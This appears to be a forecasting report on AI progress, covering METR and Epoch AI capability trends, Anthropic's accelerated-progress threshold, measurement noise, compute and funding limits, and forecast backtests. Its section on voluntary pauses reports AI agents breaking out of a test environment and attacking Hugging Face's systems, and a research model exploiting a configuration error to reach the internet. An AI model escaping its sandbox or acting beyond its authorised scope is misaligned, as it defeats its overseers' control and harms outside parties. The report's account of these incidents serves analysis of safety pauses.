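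METR's result and Epoch AI's steady trend can therefore both be right. Epoch AI tracked the best public model from any company up to the summer, while METR compared Anthropic with its own past and included models completed as late as October. If Anthropic's faster pace is real and lasting, its future releases should push the public frontier above the trend of 14 points a year. If the frontier stays on trend, much of the acceleration probably came from catching up, a one-off jump, or a gain specific to the AECI.

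### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has an official reason to measure its pace because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

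METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research.

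In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI assistance was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's figure of 1.9 instead compares today's pace with the past. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is still below two. The policy, however, compares progress with an earlier rate and requires only that AI's contribution be a plausible explanation for the increase.

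In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had also seen a private version of the August report, and said the public version understated the acceleration overall, as KSL reports.

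Anthropic's public estimate of the speed-up rose during the autumn, from 1.5 or more in September's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one on Haiku 5.5. Shortly before METR published, the company wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

METR's central estimate of about two is close enough to the threshold that the choice of baseline could determine whether Anthropic has met it. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic once sustained a faster pace than in METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, it would need to be moving at more than twice METR's baseline to meet the threshold. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including its position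 on the threshold.

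## Why a steady long-run trend can give uneven months

Earlier releases suggest that the next few months will be too short a period for forecasters to tell whether the pace of progress has doubled or progress has stalled. Record scores on the ECI since September 2024 lie close to a straight line that rises by 14 points a year, but in some periods of several months the best score barely moved, and in others it rose far faster than the line.

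### Uneven stretches on a straight line

Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 gives the dates and scores of every record. The table below divides them into six consecutive periods.

| Period | Best ECI score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September to 17 December 2024 | 136.6 to 142.7 | 23 |
| 17 December 2024 to 7 August 2025 | 142.7 to 150.0 | 11 |
| 7 August to 17 November 2025 | 150.0 to 150.3 | 1 |
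| 17 November to 11 December 2025 | 150.3 to 155.1 | 73 |
| 11 December 2025 to 23 April 2026 | 155.1 to 161.7 | 18 |
| 23 April to 31 August 2026 | 161.7 to 162.5 | 2 |

By 17 November 2025, the record had risen by only 0.3 points in more than three months. Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, and the two models brought the record back to the long-run line.

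The summer of 2026 was similar. By the end of August, the best score was 2.7 points below the line, or a little over two months behind. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it an ECI of 166, and another edition of the index gives 167. Both scores are above Epoch AI's line, which was fitted without Astra and passed through 165.3 on that date.

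A forecast that extended the fast pace of late 2024 would have put the score at about 157 by August 2025, seven points too high. One that extended the slow pace of autumn 2025 would have put it at about 151 by June 2026, more than 11 points too low.

### Releases and training runs come in steps

The public frontier moves only when a company releases a model. The 13 records in Epoch AI's table came 16 to 104 days apart, 53 days on average, and each raised the top score by 0.3 to 6.0 points. Gaps used to be longer. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model had led for as long by July 2026.

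Releases also bunch together. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed eight days later. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a separate composite of tests and came second to Fable 5.2. Moving the end of a measurement of the pace from 8 November to 18 November would therefore add both models.

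A release based on a larger training run usually improves more than one based only on better methods. By Ho and colleagues' average figures, a fivefold increase in compute adds about 6.5 ECI points, and a year of better methods adds about 7. A company might make its fivefold increase in one annual run and release an update every two months with whatever its researchers have found since the last. Five of the updates would add about 1.2 points each, and the one based on the new run would add about 7.7. The company would appear to improve at 7 points a year for ten months and then at 46 points a year for two, even though its research progress and budget had followed a constant trend.

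The industry's frontier is smoother than this because several companies run on different schedules. It can still go flat when the leading companies are all between large runs, or when one of them pauses training.

### Measurement error beside a few months' progress

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.0 to 164.9. That interval is 5.9 points wide. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, the uncertainty about this one model's score is as large as about five months of progress.

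Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 0.8 points higher, compared with the 1.8 points expected from the trend. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 90% margin on the difference would be about 4.4 points in either direction. The true change could then have been anything from a fall of 3.6 points to a gain of 5.1 points, and a gain that large in 47 days is equivalent to 40 points a year.

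The errors are probably not independent, though. A mistake in how far the scale stretches above GPT-5, one of its two fixed points, would move all the newest models up or down together. The records are also typically about 1.2 points from the long-run line, less than the typical error of 1.8 points that GPT-5.5 Pro's interval implies. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version of the index that allows direct comparisons between models. These comparisons are more useful than checking whether two intervals overlap, because they can account for errors that the models share.

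Scores also change between editions, often by about a point and sometimes by more. Soon after Claude Opus 5's release in July, the newsletter Smol AI reported that the model had an ECI of 159, two points behind Fable 5. In the September table, Opus 5 had 161.6 and was less than a point behind. That 2.6-point revision equals more than two months of progress on the trend. Comparing scores from different editions can therefore create or hide a jump, so it is safer to take both from the same edition. For instance, Lee's figures put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, a gap of 4 points. Comparing Astra's 166 with Sol's 161.1 from the September table would make the gap look almost a point larger.

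How evaluators handle refusals is another source of error. Fable 5's safeguards refused some test questions, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators could either count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. If Opus 4.8 solved half of those tasks, counting them all as failures instead would lower the success rate by 4 percentage points. Adding more questions of the same kind would not remove this difference.

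### The flat and steep parts of a benchmark

Scores on a single benchmark rise even less evenly than the ECI because they follow an S-curve. In the following invented example, scores run from 0 to 100% and each fivefold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

| Fivefold increases in compute | Score | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | |
| 1 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
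| 2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| 3 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 5 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 6 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 7 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 8 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

If each step takes a year, someone who follows only this benchmark sees almost no progress in the first year, a breakthrough in the fourth and fifth, and a stall by the eighth, even though compute grows at the same rate throughout.

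Real scores can climb this steeply. In Epoch AI's benchmark data, a version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI of 138.8 scored 8% on FrontierMath, and a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142.0 scored 19%. The frontier ECI rises by that much in less than three months. The same version of GPT-5 mini had already reached 78% on a mock mathematics competition, where it had less room to improve. A chart of either benchmark alone would give a different impression of the same period.

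Scores can rise suddenly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, it reported a best score of 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the release. These scores come from the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the puzzles. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with other software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working text, so mixing results from the two setups would make the rise look larger.

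The score rose by 30 percentage points before Opus 5 and by 33 after it. The odds of success, however, grew about 86-fold up to July and about fourfold from July to September. Measured by odds, most of the progress happened while the score was still below a third.

The S-curve explains only part of the rise. Between March and September, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points. On the original ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21, that gain multiplies the odds of success by about 5, but on ARC-AGI-3 the odds grew more than 300-fold. Either the new benchmark has a much steeper slope, or models improved at this kind of task much faster than at most others. Such ratios are also unreliable when the starting score is close to zero, because a few extra successes can increase the odds several-fold.

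GPT-6 Astra improved much less on other tests. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75, but the score doesn't measure speed. In Lee's separate figures for mathematics and software engineering, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software was 3 points below Claude Fable 5.1. Someone who follows only software benchmarks would not have seen a new leader in September's most prominent release.

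The same unevenness affects people's impressions of a new model. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for long, difficult or complex work, but expects most users to find it no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday purposes. Everyday requests are often near the top of their S-curves, where even a much stronger model does only slightly better. A high pass mark can also hide progress on tasks near the bottom of their S-curves. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from Epoch AI and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees, so the pass mark alone doesn't distinguish the two models at the top of the ECI from the other four.

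### A line through records is a line through maxima

Epoch AI fits its trend only to models that were the best on the index at release. A record is the highest of many scores, and each score includes some error. Error in a new score can therefore raise the record but can't lower it.

This makes records slightly too high on average. If two equally capable models each have a typical error of 1.8 points, the higher score will be about 1 point above their true ability on average. With five such models the excess is about 2 points, and with ten it is nearly 3. The excess is smaller if the models share some of the same errors. A constant excess would raise the trend line without changing its slope, but if companies release more frontier models each year, the excess grows and the trend looks a little steeper than it is.

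A record set partly by luck also tends to be followed by a flat stretch, because the next model has to beat both the old model's ability and its luck. This may explain some of the quiet summer of 2026. If the errors in their scores were independent, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that Opus 5 was really better than Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, was also close at 161.1, but a chart of records leaves out both it and Opus 5.

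A month without a record also adds no data point to the fit. Epoch AI downloaded its data on 1 September, but the line's fitted range ends on 9 June, when Fable 5 came out, so the flat summer did not affect the slope. Adding the record that still stood on 31 August as an extra point lowers the slope only from 14.2 to 13.6 points a year.

### How long a change in pace takes to show

The noise matters less over longer periods because its size stays about the same while the expected gain grows. Between the end of September 2024 and the end of June 2026, the best score rose at a yearly rate of 8 to 24 points when measured over single quarters, 10 to 17 over half-years, and 12 to 15 over full years.

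A rough calculation shows how long a forecaster needs to wait to detect a change of pace. If records typically lie 1.2 points from the trend line, the difference between two of them has a 90% margin of about 2.7 points. With independent errors as large as those of the newest models, the margin is about 4.4 points. The table shows how far a change of pace would move the frontier from its old path, and how many months it would take to have about a four-in-five chance of exceeding each margin.

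| Change from 14 points a year | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops or doubles | 3.5 points | 7 points | 14 points | 4 to 6 months |
| Falls or rises by half | 1.8 points | 3.5 points | 7 points | 7 to 11 months |
| Falls or rises by a quarter | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.5 points | 14 to 23 months |

These waits leave out uncertainty about the old trend and the gap before the next release, which can add a month or two. As a working rule, three months of results aren't enough to distinguish a real change from noise unless the change is extreme. Six months can be enough to detect that progress has stopped or doubled its pace, and about a year can be enough to detect a 50% change in pace. A 25% change could easily go undetected for most of an eighteen-month forecast.

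One release, such as GPT-6 Astra, is weak evidence of whether the pace of progress has changed. At a steady pace, the expected record on the day Astra came out was about 165.3. If the pace had doubled when Fable 5 was released in June, it would have been about 168.6. Astra's score of 167 is almost exactly halfway between the two, while the 166 in Lee's edition is closer to the steady forecast. Adding the 167 to Epoch AI's fit raises the slope by only about 0.3 points a year.

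One disappointing model is also weak evidence of a slowdown. GPT-4.5 scored below the older o1 in February 2025, but the frontier had risen more than seven points by August. A model can fall short because its developer aimed for low cost, chose a poor training recipe or released it before a larger training run had finished. A slowdown becomes more likely when several leading developers fall short over a period long enough for each to release its next large model.

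Epoch AI's prediction interval is wide, so a score must be far from the trend to count as a surprise. For each date, the interval covers 90% of the scores expected from the next record-setting model. Its lower edge did not reach Fable 5's score until 17 September, 100 days after that model's release. For 12 November, three days after Fable 5.2 appeared, the interval runs from 164.5 to 174.1. If the frontier's pace had doubled in June and remained at that level, a model on the new path would have scored about 174 that week, still inside the interval.

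## Whether compute will keep growing fast enough

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A forecast that extends the capability trend to a future date assumes that this growth will continue. Developers can probably keep multiplying their compute for the next eighteen months, though growth may be slower than fivefold a year. Limits on funding and the length of training runs matter more towards 2030. Developers can also choose to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did in 2026.

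### Where the fivefold growth comes from

The fivefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Developers achieve it by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying faster ones. An older breakdown by Epoch AI, based on models for which total growth was about 4.2-fold a year, estimated each part:

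| Source of growth | Yearly factor | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three factors multiply to only about 3.6, because Epoch AI lacked some of the figures for some models.

Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year. Together, these imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, with most of the increase coming from higher spending. In an earlier paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

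Longer training runs can't add to compute growth forever. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI estimates that runs lengthen by a factor of about 1.4 a year and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods and may still finish first. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else sped up, compute growth would fall from fivefold a year to roughly 3.3- to 3.6-fold. Based on Ho and colleagues' average figures, that would lower the present gain of 14 ECI points a year by about 1.5.

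### Training runs are outgrowing the chip supply

The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains why the early growth was so fast. The semiconductor industry already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could turn its factories over to AI, but that existing capacity is finite.

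The compute used in frontier training runs has grown each year by about twice the factor that the supply of new chips has. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year of this difference. The remaining factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year has to come from each run using a larger share of the world's chips.

If run lengths and shares both stopped rising, frontier training compute could grow only as fast as the supply. By Ho and colleagues' figures, 2.5-fold annual growth adds about 3.7 ECI points a year, compared with 6.5 from fivefold growth. If methods kept improving at the same rate, the overall pace of progress would fall by about a fifth, and the slowdown could take more than a year to show in the scores.

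A rough calculation suggests that the largest data centres could support the trend for a while longer. Epoch AI puts the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each H100 completes 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, about 40% of its maximum, the site could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is ten times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it will reach that level in about December 2026.

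Beyond that point, one site is no longer enough to finish a training run of the size the trend predicts in 100 days. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A run on the trend would by then need about 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP, which would occupy all of Hyperion for about 220 days. Developers can spread a run across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5, and lower-precision arithmetic would let each chip perform more operations per second.

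Outsiders can't confirm that the fivefold trend has held since Grok 4. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra came from its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each chip did the work of three H100s, 100,000 of them would perform about 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is twice Grok 4's total but about a third of what the trend implies for September 2026. A run three times as long, or with three times as many chips, would match the trend.

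### Money, memory and electricity

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates from company results that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion for the year. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a combined trillion dollars that year.

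A trillion dollars would be about 37% above the 2026 plans, a smaller percentage increase than this year's. If a dollar again buys 49% more performance, the four companies would add about twice as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026. Other buyers could raise that figure. SpaceX plans to increase its investment from $88 billion to $278 billion, mostly for its Colossus sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. Including SpaceX raises the growth to about 2.3 times, close to the present rate of 2.5. These estimates assume that chips keep a constant share of the budgets.

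The companies are running out of spare cash to pay for this. Fitzgerald finds that the four had $62 billion of free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Bank of America's highest estimate for the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027 is $1,163 billion, which would leave them about $163 billion short, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). They can borrow the difference. Five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. But growth in spending now depends more on lenders and shareholders, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on the first trading day after its results.

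Compute growth also depends on how quickly suppliers can deliver capacity. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside providers were late delivering capacity. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that only a few manufacturers make in volume, and new memory factories take years to build. A memory shortage could limit the number of working AI chips even if Nvidia and its rivals had enough processors.

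Electricity is a constraint that takes longer to relieve. The largest data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and connecting one to the grid can require new lines and power stations. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

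### Chips for training or for customers

Customers compete with researchers for chips. Google's models now process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year ago, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Anthropic says in its stock-market prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute.

So far, Anthropic has nevertheless moved its spending towards research. These figures from the prospectus, partly estimated, appear in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026):

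| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8x |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3x |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9x |

The last category grew almost fivefold in a year, but it also includes experiments and Anthropic's own staff's use of Claude, so the largest training runs may have grown at a different rate. The category's share of the total rose from about half to two-thirds, a shift that can't continue for long. Even if Anthropic stopped serving customers, research compute would rise by only another 50%, equal to about three months of fivefold annual growth, and the company would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

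Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster than its compute bill. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Research compute can keep growing at the recent rate only if revenue or outside funding grows to match.

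### Limits within a year and limits towards 2030

Developers have already ordered much of the compute they will use in the next year. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and a large site that will open by mid-2028 is probably already under construction. If investors lost confidence in early 2027, this would therefore affect new capacity mostly in 2028 or later. Many contracts would also be hard to get out of. In September, Reuters reported from an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that it would owe about 80% of this whether or not it used the capacity.

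Late deliveries, parts shortages, or a surge in customer demand could still slow training within a year. These problems would probably delay particular companies by weeks or months. A developer short of chips can also put off other work to protect its most important training run.

Funding is a much larger problem over four years than over eighteen months because training costs compound. If the cost of a run grows 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion today, it would reach $6.5 billion in eighteen months and $150 billion in four years. The $6.5 billion is small compared with the industry's present budgets, but $150 billion is about a fifth of what the four largest cloud companies together plan to invest in 2026. Run length also becomes more of a problem over the longer period. If frontier runs now last six months and lengthen by a factor of 1.4 a year, they will reach one year in late 2028.

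Epoch AI expects the trends it tracks to continue through 2030. This forecast seems more likely to hold for the next eighteen months than for the full period, because training compute can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips indefinitely.

### What slower compute would do to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay progress on METR's time horizon. In the paper's model, a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent. Effective compute is A × C, where A is the efficiency of methods and C is training compute.

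In their model, better methods also come from compute, because researchers need it for experiments. More experiments help, but ideas get harder to find as A rises. If experiment compute E grows at a constant rate, then A eventually does too:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm. λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiment compute grow together, as the authors assume, then

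growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Compute therefore contributes to progress through both larger training runs and the experiments that improve methods. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too, so this forecast is more pessimistic than the earlier calculations in which methods kept improving at their old rate.

The paper gives illustrative values of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, if compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year, which is close to the seven-month doubling that METR first reported. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes between 13 and 14 months to double.

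Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Methods are nearly constant within each family, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Correcting for uneven ratios of training text to model size raised this to 95%. But most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the result as decisive.

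The slowdown scenario uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than on the old trend.

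A slowdown would delay distant milestones more because more of the path to them lies in the slow period. If progress ran at half speed from the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late. A milestone due in 2027 would not be delayed. The scenario is a risk to forecasts for the 2030s, but it gives little reason to expect a slowdown in the next eighteen months.

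Whitfill and colleagues also modeled diminishing returns to compute, which their data weakly suggest. Under that assumption, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

AI researchers could make a larger difference. In the version of the model that includes labour, if compute normally grows fourfold a year, the effective research workforce would have to grow six- to sevenfold a year to offset a halving of compute growth. Hiring people can't achieve that, but AI might, if Cotra is right about how much it already helps Anthropic's staff. The authors say that their main model rules out runaway progress from software alone, because it treats compute as the only constraint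 on new methods.

### The speed-up that compute doesn't explain

Their central relation did not hold in 2024, when the horizon's growth rose from about threefold to tenfold a year. Strict proportionality would have required compute growth to rise from fourfold to about 16-fold a year. Nothing in Epoch AI's data suggests such a jump, and growth in chip sales slowed over the same period.

The likely reason is the shift towards reinforcement learning and longer thinking. The paper's compute figures leave out the compute models use while answering, and its equation for methods describes smooth progress rather than the arrival of a new technique.

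The effect of slower compute growth on the forecast depends on whether the extra progress would shrink too. Suppose the horizon now grows tenfold a year and compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale. If reinforcement learning made every increase in compute more productive, horizon growth would halve on the same scale, to about 3.2-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. If the extra progress came from methods that don't depend on growing compute, only the older, threefold part would halve, and the horizon would still grow about 5.5-fold a year, doubling every five months.

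Compute growth never slowed in 2024 and 2025, so evidence from those years can't distinguish between these cases. Reinforcement learning can't grow faster than the total compute budget for long, so the second case looks too optimistic for a slowdown that lasts several years. Over eighteen months, new methods could still hide much of the slowdown's effect.

### Pauses by choice

OpenAI slowed its training twice in 2026 for reasons unrelated to money or chips. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed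 on hold while smaller runs and other research continued. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

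In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so users waited weeks longer for an improved model.

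Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It does not intend to slow down much further on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will slow down more broadly only if the rest of the industry does too.

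A two-week pause moves a model to a later date on a chart of capability against time but doesn't change its position on a chart of capability against compute, because the same methods and the same number of FLOP still produce the same score. A forecaster who sees only the dates could mistake the delay for diminishing returns.

The pauses so far were too short to affect the trend much. At 14 ECI points a year, OpenAI would have lost about half a point in the two-week pause and about 0.4 in the 11-day one if all progress had stopped. The total, about one point, is less than the usual error in a frontier model's score. The true loss was probably smaller because much of OpenAI's research continued.

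Repeated pauses would matter more. A developer that stopped all progress for one month in every six would advance a sixth more slowly on average, however many chips it owned. Lasting restrictions could also mean that the same amount of compute produces a somewhat weaker model, if models learn less from reinforcement learning without internet access or if monitoring uses part of each run's compute. OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping development when it can't make a system safe enough, so further pauses are possible at any time and can't be predicted from trends in chips and spending.

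## How forecasts built on these trends have fared

Among forecasts made in 2025, METR's extrapolation and the expert panels' forecasts were too low, and the scenario *AI 2027* was too high. Of the forecasts for single benchmarks, some were too high and others too low.

Outsiders rarely know how much compute a new model took to train, so most forecasters work from dates. They extend a general measure of capability over time and convert it into a benchmark score or the length of task a model can complete. Then they decide which result would indicate a milestone, such as AI that could replace a company's programmers. They can use fitted curves for the first two steps, but the last is mostly judgement.

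### Six routes to a benchmark score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting the best models' benchmark scores. Each starts from either the logarithm of training compute or the release date. Two predict the score directly with a sigmoid. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then a sigmoid to convert that measure into a score. One such measure is Elo, a rating from the website Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other is PC-1, the single component that accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Ruan and colleagues' benchmark data.

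For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each route to the earlier groups and forecast the best models in the next one, on six benchmarks. These were the typical errors, calculated in a way that gives large misses extra weight:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
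| Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The best method predicted PC-1 from release date, then used PC-1 to make the forecast. Release date probably predicts well because it reflects better methods as well as added compute. It did better only for frontier models. Across all models, compute was the better predictor (10.2 points against 14.6), since companies release small models alongside large ones. The ranking is tentative, because few models were at the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months.

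For their actual forecast, the researchers used the second-best method, which predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because almost every frontier model had a public Elo rating. They made one forecast for models running in simple agent software and another for the best public results, which often depend on software tailored to the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple software and 62% with the best.

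### What happened by the start of 2026

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast some of the same results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median answers and the outcomes. The next table compares both with Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's result gets 1. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.

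| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

A forecast of no change from the survey's starting scores would have missed by 9 points, 47 points and 0.52. The trend missed by less each time (6 points, 16 points and 0.40), though only slightly less on RE-Bench.

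Part of the RE-Bench error comes from an uneven comparison. Pimpale and colleagues had results only from agents that METR had made little effort to optimise, and warned that their forecast might be too low. The final score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. The forecast had models matching the human experts around December 2026, about a year later than they did. The actual date fell within the 95% interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so it was likely to contain the date.

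SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which both forecasts were too high, and flaws in the benchmark may partly explain why. Epoch AI doubted this at first. It estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty, and found that 87% had been solved by at least one model. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

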